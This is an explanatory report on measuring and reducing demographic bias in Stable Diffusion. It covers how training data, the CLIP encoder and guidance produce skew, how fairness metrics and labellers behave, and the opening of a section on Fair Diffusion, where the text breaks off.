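# Debiasing Stable Diffusion: Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning, and how much they reduce measured bias

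## How Stable Diffusion makes pictures of people, and where the skew comes from

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that produces a picture from a short written description, called the prompt. It came out in 2022 with downloadable weights, so researchers who study social bias in generated images often use it as a test case. The bias is easiest to see when a prompt names a person's job and nothing else about them. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) shows a row of sample pictures of a "firefighter" in which every person appears to be a white man. Skew in traits that the prompt doesn't specify is called implicit bias. The traits that researchers audit for it, mostly sex or gender, race or ethnicity, and age, are called protected attributes.

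Training a corrected model from scratch is rarely practical. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by the developers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, puts the original training at 150,000 hours on A100 chips. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct the finished model. Friedrich and colleagues, most of them in Darmstadt, released Fair Diffusion in February 2023. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, by Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) from the National University of Singapore and Sea AI Lab, followed in November and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. This report calls its method fairness finetuning. PreciseDebias, by Colton Clemmer, Junhua Ding and Yunhe Feng of the University of North Texas, appeared at the WACV conference in January 2024. Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and "the base model" means that version unmodified. Each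 method intervenes at a different point in image generation, so this section first explains how that process works.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore pictures, turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels, each with three colour values, into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with four numbers. The grid has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, and the space of such grids is called the latent space. Compression discards mostly fine detail that the eye hardly notices and keeps the content, so the sex, age and skin tone of a generated person are largely settled in latent space, before the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

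Stable Diffusion processes the prompt with a text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions until matching pairs received similar vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns one vector for each. A token's vector also depends on the words before it, so "nurse" in "a male nurse" gets a different vector from "nurse" alone. Rombach and colleagues had originally trained a text encoder together with the rest of their model. For Stable Diffusion, the developers instead used CLIP's already trained encoder and froze it, so any associations it had learned at OpenAI stayed unchanged. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page lists the same frozen encoder for that later version.

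The largest part is the U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. Its one task is to predict noise. In training, the developers took a captioned picture, compressed it, mixed in a known amount of random noise and had the U-Net guess that noise. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of the guess:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

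Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, $c$ the caption's vectors and $\epsilon_\theta$ the U-Net's estimate of the noise. The caption reaches the U-Net through cross-attention. At several layers, the U-Net computes how relevant each token is to each region of the grid and gives that region a mix of the tokens' vectors, weighted by relevance.

To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise, $z_T$, and runs the U-Net over and over. At each denoising step it subtracts part of the predicted noise. In the form that Shen and colleagues give, transferred to latent space, one step is

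$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t w_t$$

where $\beta_t$ is the share of noise that training added at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ equals $1-\beta_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $t$, and $\sigma_t w_t$ is a small dose of fresh noise. Training typically spreads the noise over 1,000 steps; in use, faster variants of the formula get by with about 50. The decoder then converts the last grid, $z_0$, into an image.

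Two pictures from the same prompt differ because their random noise differs. The program never randomly picks a person's sex or race as a separate step, so the share of women among a thousand "firefighters" is the share of noise samples that the denoising steps turn into a woman. Implicit bias is therefore visible only in a large batch of pictures, not in a single one.

One more device bears on the skew. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed a way to make pictures follow the prompt more closely, and Stable Diffusion relies on it. In the later stages of training the developers blanked out 10 per cent of the captions, so that one U-Net learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each denoising step the program then makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

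$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

In words: start from the prediction without a prompt, and move in the direction of the prediction with it, $s$ times as far as the gap between the two. The number $s$ is the guidance scale, and the sample code on the model card sets it to 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$, where $s=1+w$.)

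Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety, as Ho and Salimans showed on pictures of animals and objects. An invented example suggests what this could do to pictures of people. Suppose that men would make up 80 per cent of firefighters generated without guidance and 55 per cent of people generated without a prompt, and that nothing else varied. Ideal guidance reweights each picture by how much more common the prompt makes it, which is 80/55 for men and 20/45 for women. At a scale of 2, the reweighting applies once, and the share of men rises from 80 to 93 per cent. At 7.5, women would almost disappear. Real guidance doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and Ho and Salimans warn that a trained network's predictions need not correspond to any such reweighting, but the example shows how guidance can widen an existing gap even though it has no demographic content.

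### Captions, associations and amplification

The most obvious source of the skew is the training data. Stable Diffusion learned from English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of links to images on the open web. According to its model card, "white and western cultures are often set as the default" as a result. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million human figures in a smaller collection of the same kind. About 42 per cent were men and 35 per cent women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. About 28 per cent were white, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the figures had no usable cue to race or ethnicity.

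For a prompt such as "a firefighter", overall shares in the training data matter less than who appears in the pictures captioned with that word. Girrbach and colleagues took more than two thousand social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and measured the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained each word. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate at least a hundred pictures per category and compared the two shares. The correlation was 0.80, and a straight line accounted for 64 and 63 per cent of the variation. Combining this with similar results for CLIP, they conclude that 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias is predictable from the data. That figure measures how well the data predict differences in gender balance between words. It doesn't show whether the model amplifies those imbalances, since a model that doubled every one would still fit a straight line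 perfectly. The analysis also used LAION-400M as a substitute for the larger collection, and the results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words co-occurred with people who were not white.

Whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skew in its training data depends on which captions one compares. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompt wordings. For each occupation, they measured how far the share of women was from 50 per cent, both in the generated pictures and in training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share in the generated pictures was on average 12.57 percentage points further from 50 per cent, which looks like strong amplification.

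Much of the gap comes from how people write captions. They tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. Captions stated the sex in 68 per cent of the pictures of female mechanics, but only 30 per cent of those of male mechanics. A bare prompt like "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles only the captions that don't mention sex, and the pictures with those captions are more skewed. Women were 25 per cent of all the engineers in the training pictures, but 10 per cent of those whose captions didn't mention sex, and 10 per cent of the generated engineers. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions that didn't mention sex and were worded much like the prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points, and to 3.59 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points overall, and to 2.05 for captions that didn't mention sex.

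So a good part of the apparent amplification comes from using unusually short prompts, though anyone who types "an engineer" still gets women in one picture out of ten. The result also doesn't rule out guidance as a cause of skew. Seshadri and colleagues made ten pictures per caption and pooled them by occupation, so if guidance pushed one caption towards all men and another towards all women, the pooled share would barely change. Wording alone can reverse the skew, as when "a portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

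The text encoder has associations of its own. *MoESD* (2024) reports that a clear boundary separates the encoder's vectors for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations before the U-Net runs, and concludes that correcting the U-Net alone is not enough. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) argue that such associations can skew the pictures. If the vectors for "nurse" are close enough to those for "woman nurse", and if small changes in the vectors cause only small changes in the predicted noise, then the two prompts must produce nearly the same range of pictures, with few male nurses. They admit that "close enough" is a very strong condition in their proof, so their experiment is the better evidence. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures for "nurse", "philosopher" and "person", but supplied text vectors in which "nurse"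 was nearer to "woman" and "philosopher" nearer to "man". The model still produced mostly female nurses and mostly male philosophers, while "person" split about evenly. The experiment covers only three words, but it shows that balanced training pictures do not guarantee balanced output.

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) measured the skew at successive stages of image generation. They took 418 captions about a "person" or "people", wrote a feminine and a masculine version of each, and generated all three pictures from the same starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text vectors of the neutral captions had an average similarity of 0.931 to the masculine versions and 0.909 to the feminine ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After the last denoising step, the similarities between the latent grids were 0.798 and 0.770, and the finished pictures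 showed the same skew. The skew toward men is thus present from the text stage on. It is harder to tell how much each later stage adds, because a gap of 0.02 between text vectors can't be compared directly with a gap of 0.03 between latent grids.

Nobody has yet measured how much each of these parts contributes to the skew. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's contribution from LAION's because OpenAI never published CLIP's training data. Friedrich and colleagues found skew in LAION, in CLIP and in the generated pictures, and attributed the differences between them to a "complex interplay". The parts are also hard to separate because the U-Net learned from LAION's pictures what to draw in response to CLIP's vectors. Even if the pictures were balanced, the encoder might still place "nurse" beside "woman", and a U-Net paired with a neutral encoder would still have been trained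 on far more pictures of male firefighters than female ones.

### Where a correction can go in

A correction can act at a different stage from the one that introduced the skew, which helps because the source is hard to locate. Short of full retraining, developers can intervene at four points: the prompt, the text encoder's output, the noise prediction and the weights.

PreciseDebias uses a language model to add demographic details to the prompt before it reaches Stable Diffusion. A method can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the vectors that the text encoder produces from it. Shen and colleagues cite debiasVL, a 2023 method that removes from these vectors the directions that carry the bias.

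Fair Diffusion changes the noise prediction and leaves the user's prompt as typed. It adds a term to the guidance formula that pushes each denoising step towards a description such as "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, according to a random draw. Friedrich and colleagues encode these descriptions separately from the prompt, partly to keep the rest of the picture as it was. Shen and colleagues nevertheless class the method with prompting, as if it added the words "male" or "female" to the prompt.

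Fairness finetuning trains the model further until the people in its pictures match a chosen distribution. In Shen and colleagues' version, this training can change the text encoder, the U-Net or a handful of soft tokens. Soft tokens are vectors placed before the prompt like extra words, but they correspond to no actual word because training sets their values directly. For the larger networks, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, stored as the product of two thin matrices.

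Where a method intervenes also determines who can use it and how much computation it needs. Rewriting a prompt doesn't require access to the image model's internals, so it could in principle work with a commercial system behind a web page. Fair Diffusion needs access to the noise predictions and runs the U-Net extra times at every step, for every picture. Finetuning requires a round of training first, but afterwards generating a picture takes about as much computation as it did before.

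## How demographic bias is scored

The effect of any debiasing method shows only in the mix of people across many pictures, so nearly every test follows the same routine. Researchers generate a batch of pictures from one prompt using different starting noise, label the people in them by sex, race or age, and compare each group's share with the share they regard as fair. They repeat this for dozens or thousands of prompts and average the results.

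Studies differ in how many pictures they generate and how they label them. Shen and colleagues tested 50 occupations kept out of training. They generated 60 pictures per prompt to measure gender, 80 for race and 160 for the two combined, and had a classifier label the largest face in each picture. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 47,040 prompts but only 8 pictures for each. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, labelled them by answering questions about the most prominent person. For the prompt "an attractive person", it labelled 90 per cent of the base model's pictures as showing a woman, 79 per cent a white person and 99 per cent a young person.

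Luo and colleagues also tested Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning with BiasIG, so its scoring rules affect the results for all three. Its forerunner, *FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), used 2,654 prompts and 800 images for each prompt. The BiasIG preprint circulated as *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

### Defaults and requests

Most tests measure implicit bias, using prompts such as "a nurse" that don't specify sex, race or age. Explicit prompts specify one of these, as in "a male nurse", and test for explicit bias, which is a model's failure to show the specified attribute. BiasIG has both kinds of prompt for 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite adjectives such as "rich" and "poor", and 11 sets of social relations such as husband and wife. It distinguishes two sexes, three age bands and four races, nine attributes in total, so it has roughly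 nine explicit prompts for every implicit one.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, added surroundings, expressions and clothing to BiasIG's prompts, making them longer than "a photo of a nurse" and closer to real captions. Seshadri and colleagues found that wording alone can change the skew, so the bias BiasIG measures in the base model may differ from the bias measured with short templates.

The explicit bias score is the share of pictures that show the attribute in the prompt:

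$$S_{\text{exp}}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If 92 of 100 pictures for "photo of a White vendor" show a white person, the score is 0.92, or 92 on the 0 to 100 scale used in the results tables. Averaging can hide large differences between prompts. A model that always drew women would score 0 for "a male nurse", 100 for "a female nurse" and 50 overall, the same as a model that got each prompt right half the time.

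In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that BiasIG does not record whether a request agrees with a stereotype or contradicts it. They wrote three versions of each of 1,831 scenes, one neutral, one naming the stereotypical attribute and one naming its opposite, and generated three images of each version with Qwen-Image, a recent image model. For scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype but only 54 per cent of requests for the opposite. A single average over both kinds of request would have hidden this difference. These are hard cases, because they chose scenes in which Qwen-Image leans towards the stereotype.

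### What counts as fair

Whether a given share of women counts as biased depends on the target distribution. Shen and colleagues' bias metric uses equal shares as the target, so women should make up half of the people shown in every occupation, and each of four racial groups a quarter. Their training method accepts other targets, and in one experiment they aimed for 75 per cent young and 25 per cent old people. The metric can't measure bias against an unequal target, so for age they reported the share of old people directly.

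BiasIG's target for sex and age within an occupation is the US workforce, as counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its target for everything else, including race in every occupation, is the world population. Luo and colleagues chose the US figures because they are complete and fit the benchmark's list of occupations. They also rely on older research, including a 1992 study, which found that the mix of sexes and ages within an occupation differs little between developed economies. They describe their targets as "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets".

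Scoring against a workforce target assumes that the present labour market is fair, so a model that reproduces its segregation exactly gets a perfect score. The same pictures count as biased under an equal-shares target. Luo and colleagues describe PreciseDebias as using yet another target, the demographic shares of the United States, for every prompt. A method built for one target can therefore score lower when others test it against a different one, even if it does exactly what its developers intended.

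### From shares to a number

Shen and colleagues compute the pairwise frequency gap. With $K$ groups, and $f_i$ the share of pictures that show group $i$, it is the average difference in share between every two groups:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\lvert f_i-f_j\rvert$$

A gap of 0 means equal shares. With two sexes there is only one pair to compare, so a set of 80 men and 20 women has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

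BiasIG's implicit bias score runs the other way, with higher numbers for less bias. It treats the generated shares $\mathbf p$ and the target shares $\mathbf q$ as two arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Then it rescales the result:

$$S_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf q}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf q\rVert}+1\right)$$

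The rescaling maps cosines from −1 to 1 onto a range from 0 to 1, again printed as 0 to 100. Because shares are never negative, the cosine between two sets of shares is never below 0, so the score is never below 50. The minimum is even higher when the target is equal shares. The table shows some invented cases with that target.

| People in 100 pictures | Pairwise frequency gap | Implicit bias score |
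|---|---|---|
| 50 men, 50 women | 0 | 100 |
| 60 men, 40 women | 0.20 | 99.0 |
| 80 men, 20 women | 0.60 | 92.9 |
| 100 men | 1.00 | 85.4 |
| Four races, 25 each | 0 | 100 |
| Four races, 70, 10, 10 and 10 | 0.30 | 84.7 |
| Four races, only one shown | 0.50 | 75.0 |

A model that never draws a woman thus gets the worst possible gap, 1.0, but an implicit score of 85.4, which most readers would take for a good mark. The base model's pictures of "an attractive person", about nine in ten of them women, would have a gap of 0.79 and a score of 89.2. The two metrics also respond differently to progress. Cutting the share of men from 100% to 80%, then to 60% and then to 50% lowers the gap by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the implicit score rises by 7.5 points, 6.2 and 1. The implicit score therefore improves most when an extreme imbalance is reduced and changes little as the split nears parity.

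The maximum gap depends on the number of groups, $K$, so gaps for different attributes can't be compared directly. If a model shows only one group, the gap is $2/K$, which is 1.0 for two genders, 0.5 for four races and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race. As a share of the maximum, the base model's average gap is smaller for gender (67 per cent) than for race or the combinations (both 84 per cent), even though the raw gap is largest for gender (0.67, compared with 0.42 for race and 0.21 for the combinations).

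Cosine similarity can give odd results when the targets are unequal. Suppose the target for nurses is 90 per cent women, to match the workforce. A model that draws equal numbers of male and female nurses scores 89.0, while a model that draws no men scores 99.7. Few people would call the second model less biased, but it scores higher because it misses the target by only ten percentage points, while the first misses by forty.

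Luo and colleagues score a whole model by taking weighted averages over attributes and prompts. The weights matter because models tend to do better on sex than on race. Counting sex and race twice as much as age reproduces the published FAIntbench totals exactly. An overall score combines attributes with different floors and targets, so it can't be converted back into a share of women or of Black people.

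Some newer audits use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between generated and target shares. It works with unequal targets and equals the fraction of pictures that would have to show someone from another group to match the target. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), which audited eight image models against a worldwide reference distribution, found a distance of 0.81 for race in the model Proteus, meaning that about four in five faces would have had to change.

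### The part that chance plays

A perfectly fair model would not get a gap of 0, for the same reason that 60 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 30 heads. The gap counts every departure from equality as positive, so chance departures can't cancel when one averages over prompts. For $n$ pictures and $K$ equally likely groups, the expected gap is approximately

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi K n}}$$

With Shen and colleagues' sample sizes, even a perfectly fair model would score on average about .10 for gender (60 pictures), .06 for four races (80 pictures) and .03 for eight combined groups (160 pictures). The lowest average racial gap they report, .09, is only .03 above that model's expected score, and no method could have reliably reduced it to zero.

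Chance has little effect on BiasIG's overall score because the benchmark pools so many pictures. When Luo and colleagues ran the base model twice with 8 pictures per prompt, its implicit scores were 86.51 and 86.57. With 2 pictures per prompt, the two runs differed by 0.67. Differences of several points between methods are therefore not sampling noise, though a labelling error that recurs in every run could still cause them.

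Results for single prompts are much less stable. Dai and colleagues chose scenes where neutral pictures from three random seeds leaned towards the stereotype. When they redrew 300 of these scenes with three new seeds, 61 per cent still leaned that way. A striking result from a handful of pictures of one occupation may well disappear when the pictures are redrawn.

### Ignorance or discrimination

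Luo and colleagues also designed the manifestation factor $\eta$ to distinguish two patterns of bias, which they call ignorance and discrimination. A model shows ignorance when it favours one group whatever the prompt, and discrimination when it associates some groups with good words and others with bad ones. They reason that ignorance suggests a shortage of training images of some groups and discrimination suggests learned associations, so the two would need different remedies.

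The calculation takes implicit prompts in pairs, one favourable and one unfavourable, such as "rich" and "poor". The factor starts at 0.5. For each group in each pair, the program computes an adjustment

$$\alpha=k\left[(p-p')^2+(q-q')^2\right]$$

where $p$ is the group's share in the pictures of rich people, $p'$ the target for that share, $q$ and $q'$ are the same for poor people, and $k$ is a weight. If the model shows too many of the group in one case and too few in the other, $\eta$ rises by $\alpha$. If it errs in the same direction both times, $\eta$ falls by $\alpha$.

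In an invented example, the target is 20 per cent white people and the weight is 0.1. One model shows 80 per cent of rich people and 10 per cent of poor people as white, so it is 0.6 above the target for the rich and 0.1 below it for the poor. The adjustment is 0.1 × (0.36 + 0.01) = 0.037, which raises $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.537, towards discrimination. Another model shows 80 per cent of rich people and 60 per cent of poor people as white, so it is above the target for both groups. The adjustment is 0.1 × (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.052, which lowers $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.448, towards ignorance.

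The rule can classify adjustments of the same size differently, depending on which side of the target a result falls. Suppose the first model made 25 per cent of poor people white instead of 10. It would still associate wealth strongly with white people, but the whole adjustment would count as ignorance because the model would overshoot the target in both cases, though only barely for poor people. At 15 per cent, an adjustment of the same size would count as discrimination.

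A factor of $\eta = 0.5$ is also ambiguous, because a model gets this score if it has no bias or if its ignorance and discrimination balance. If a correction halved every deviation without changing its direction, each adjustment would shrink to a quarter of its size and $\eta$ would move towards 0.5. A fall in $\eta$ after debiasing can therefore mean that the model discriminates less, but the kind of bias may not have changed.

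In the older papers, FAIntbench and BIGbench, Luo and colleagues printed the formula with its signs reversed, with a plus for errors in the same direction and a minus for opposite errors. This contradicts their explanation in the text. They corrected the signs in BiasIG. The verbal definition is the same in all three papers, with a low factor meaning ignorance and a high one discrimination. The published values did not change between BIGbench and BiasIG, which suggests a misprint but doesn't prove that the code always had the right sign. Luo and colleagues made a similar mistake in the caption of BIGbench's main results table, where they wrote that lower bias scores mean less bias.

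### How well the labellers see

All these numbers depend on labels, and the labellers differ widely in quality. Luo and colleagues collected 1,000 generated pictures of people, covering all the sexes, races and ages in their scheme, and had ten trained annotators from several ethnic backgrounds label them. The majority label counted as correct, but if the top two were close, the annotators discussed the picture and voted again. Luo and colleagues then compared six automatic labellers with the human labels.

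| Labeller | Average | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, finetuned | 97.9% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 100% |
| InternVL | 85.5% | 82.1% | 74.3% | 100% |
| BLIP-2 | 81.4% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 97.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 80.1% | 61.5% | 78.9% | 100% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 73.0% | 32.4% | 88.5% | 98.2% |
| CLIP | 65.5% | 37.9% | 71.4% | 87.2% |

CLIP, which also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, was little better than chance at sorting faces into three age bands. Luo and colleagues finetuned InternVL on about 195,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces labelled by race, sex and age. The finetuning improved the model sharply, and BiasIG uses that version. FAIntbench had relied on CLIP, with hand-set thresholds to make up for its weaknesses. Its results differed from those based on human labels by 6.8 per cent on average, while the implicit scores of the seven models it compared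 lay within 3 points of one another, so its rankings are weak evidence.

Labelling errors do more than add noise. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, showed how they shift the measured share. If $p$ is the true share of women, and the classifier is right about women with probability $a_w$ and about men with probability $a_m$, the share it reports will on average be

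$$\hat p=p\,a_w+(1-p)(1-a_m)$$

The second term counts the men whom the classifier mislabels as women. If CLIP's accuracy of 87.2 per cent held equally for both sexes, a batch of 80 men and 20 women would be counted as about 72 men and 28 women, and the measured gap would shrink from 0.60 to 0.45. Equal error rates therefore make a skewed model look fairer than it is. A classifier that is worse at recognising one sex can also make a balanced model look skewed.

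Teo and colleagues checked this on generated pictures that paid workers had labelled by hand, including about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. In pictures from an older kind of image generator, a classifier with about 97 per cent accuracy still misstated a group's share by 5 per cent of its true value. When CLIP classified the Stable Diffusion pictures, the error ranged from 1.5 to 9.1 per cent, depending on the prompt. Some improvements claimed for earlier debiasing methods were smaller than these errors. Anyone who knows the two accuracies can solve the equation for $p$, and a correction of this kind reduced the largest Stable Diffusion error to 0.05 per cent. Large effects are less likely to come from classifier error. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* argues that the distance of 0.81 in Proteus could be an artefact only if the classifier had mistaken a large share of the faces that weren't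 white for white ones.

Fairness finetuning uses a classifier to train the image model. The model can learn to change the classifier's output without changing what people see in the images, so Shen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the evaluation.

Labellers also differ in how often they decline to answer. Dai and colleagues had two vision-language models judge the same pictures, with "neither" as an option. The two agreed on 77 per cent of pictures and gave opposite answers on fewer than 1 per cent, but one found the stereotype in 52 per cent of the neutral pictures and the other in 37 per cent. BiasIG's program repeats the question after an "unknown" and discards the picture if the answer stays the same, so its shares describe only the people the labeller could classify.

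When a picture shows several people, the program must also choose whom to label. Luo and colleagues rejected conventional face classifiers because they would try to label everyone in the background. Shen and colleagues mostly avoid that problem by labeling only the largest face. But labeling one person per picture doesn't measure the mix of people within it. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that a method can balance the overall shares while making the people within each picture more alike. If half the pictures of "a group of nurses" showed only women and half only men, the gap would be 0.

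### What the categories leave out

Shen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both count only two sexes, and both acknowledge that this leaves out non-binary people. Luo and colleagues add that a picture can't reveal a person's gender identity, and that guessing it from looks would rely on stereotypes.

Race raises a similar difficulty, since a generated person has no ancestry and the labeller can go only by appearance. Labelling schemes also use different categories. Shen and colleagues describe FairFace as having eight racial categories, but their classifiers confused some of them, so they merged the eight into four: Black, Indian, Asian, and a group that combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. BiasIG uses white, Black, East Asian and South Asian, and omits Latino people because their looks vary too much for a visual category. FAIntbench had included "Latino" as a fifth group,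 which also covered West Asians and southern Europeans.

What counts as equal shares depends on how people are grouped. Under Shen and colleagues' scheme, a perfectly fair model would show Indian people in a quarter of its pictures and white, Middle Eastern or Latino people in another quarter. Replacing half of a model's white people with Latino people would therefore not improve its score. Shen and colleagues also warn that classifiers trained on faces may marginalise people with atypical features, and that fixed categories do not serve people of mixed background.

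### The same model under different settings

A model's bias score can change with the number of denoising steps, even when the prompt, labeller and metric are fixed. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 without changing its weights. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent and generally rose with the number of steps. The pairwise gap changed by less than 0.08, but the share of women fell from about one in twenty to about one in eighty. Image quality, measured by an automatic score of human preference, levelled off early while the share of men kept rising.

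Roos and colleagues also trained small diffusion models on deliberately skewed data, such as digits with a typical background colour and faces whose age correlated with their sex. Bias in these models rose with the guidance scale. It could fall below the level in the training data at low settings and exceeded it at high settings, so the same model could appear to reduce or amplify bias. Roos and colleagues caution that "amplification" is meaningless without a stated baseline. For instance, comparing a model's output with workforce statistics can't show whether the model exaggerated the bias in its training data or only reproduced it.

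A debiasing method therefore needs a comparison with the unmodified model at the same number of steps and the same guidance scale. FAIntbench used different settings for different models. It ran SDXL, a larger successor to the base model, with 15 steps and a guidance scale of 7, and SDXL Turbo, an accelerated version of SDXL, with 4 steps and a scale of 1. These settings suit each model's design, but they leave some doubt about how much of a difference in scores comes from the models themselves.

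## Fair Diffusion: steering each image during generation

Fair Diffusion pushes each picture towards a randomly chosen demographic group during denoising, so that the groups balance out over many pictures. The preprint *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. A longer journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), adds measurements for age and for three more image models. Both versions begin with an audit of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, CLIP and the generated pictures for gender bias.

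### The audit

As their definition of fairness, Friedrich and colleagues chose statistical parity:

$$P(x,y=1\mid a=1)=P(x,y=1\mid a=0)$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y=1$ means that it shows, for example, a firefighter, and $a$ is the protected attribute, say 1 for women and 0 for men. A picture of a woman should then be as likely to show a firefighter as a picture of a man. Read literally, the equation also holds if women make up 40 per cent of the firefighters and 40 per cent of all the people in a collection. In practice, Fair Diffusion aims for equal shares of women and men in every occupation. It counts anything from 46 to 54 per cent women as fair, partly because gender is not strictly binary and partly because birth rates are not exactly equal.

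To audit the training data, Fair Diffusion searched LAION-5B for pictures matching prompts such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", covering over 150 occupations. It kept pictures whose CLIP similarity to the prompt was above 0.27. The search found 1.83 million pictures with recognisable faces, and a classifier trained on FairFace labelled each face as male or female. The paper then used the same prompts to generate 250 pictures per occupation with the base model, about 37,500 in all, and labelled them with the same classifier.

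Of the 150 occupations compared, 64 leaned female in the training pictures and 86 leaned male. Only about 5 per cent had almost no gender bias. In 56 per cent of occupations, the generated pictures were further from equal shares of men and women than the training pictures, which Friedrich and colleagues call amplification. In 22 per cent, the shares in the generated and training pictures were within four percentage points of each other, so the model reflected the bias in its data. In the remaining 22 per cent, it reduced the bias. For example, "coach" was about as skewed in the generated pictures as in the training data, "designer" was less skewed but still outside the fair band, and "aide" changed from leaning towards one gender to leaning towards the other.

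Seshadri and colleagues objected to comparisons like the one behind the 56 per cent figure, and cited this audit as an example. When they compared prompts only with similar captions, much of the apparent amplification disappeared. Their numbers don't apply directly to the audit, because its training pictures were selected by appearance rather than caption wording, but the pictures in both studies come from the same collection.

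The search may have distorted the comparison in the opposite direction. If CLIP matches men to "firefighter" more readily than women, the search will find too few women, making the training data look more male than they are and the amplification look smaller. Friedrich and colleagues kept the similarity threshold low to limit this. Chance can also affect results near the four-point cut-off, because the share of women in 250 pictures has a standard deviation of about three points when the true share is one half.

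They tested CLIP itself with the image Embedding Association Test, which checks whether CLIP places pictures of men and women nearer to different themes. For each picture of a person, the test calculates an association: the average cosine similarity to pictures of one theme, such as science, minus the average similarity to pictures of a contrasting theme, such as the arts. A positive association means that the person's picture lies closer to science. The effect size $d$ is the average association for men minus the average for women, divided by the standard deviation of all the associations. With 40 pictures of each sex, $d$ was 0.63 for science against the arts, 0.57 for engineering against caregiving and 0.58 for career against family. The p-values were 0.01 or lower, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

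Friedrich and colleagues then compared white men with Black women and obtained much larger effects, of 1.48, 1.57 and 0.99. They conclude that racial bias amplifies the gender bias in CLIP. The evidence for this is thin, because each group contained only three pictures. Six pictures can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test that compares all of them can hardly give a p-value below 0.05. Two of the three comparisons had a p-value of 0.05 and the other had 0.1. The test also compares encoded pictures, while Stable Diffusion contains only CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI trained the two encoders to match, so the result suggests a similar bias in the text encoder but doesn't measure it.

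### From the lookup table to the noise prediction

Fair Diffusion checks each prompt against a lookup table that lists concepts that need correcting, with instructions for each. Any user can edit the table. When someone types "a photo of the face of a firefighter", the entry for "firefighter" supplies two short descriptions, "male person" and "female person", and a target distribution, such as 50 per cent each. The program draws one description at random from that distribution, then promotes it throughout the picture and suppresses the other. The draw doesn't depend on what the model would have shown anyway, so a picture that was going to show a woman may be pushed towards showing a man.

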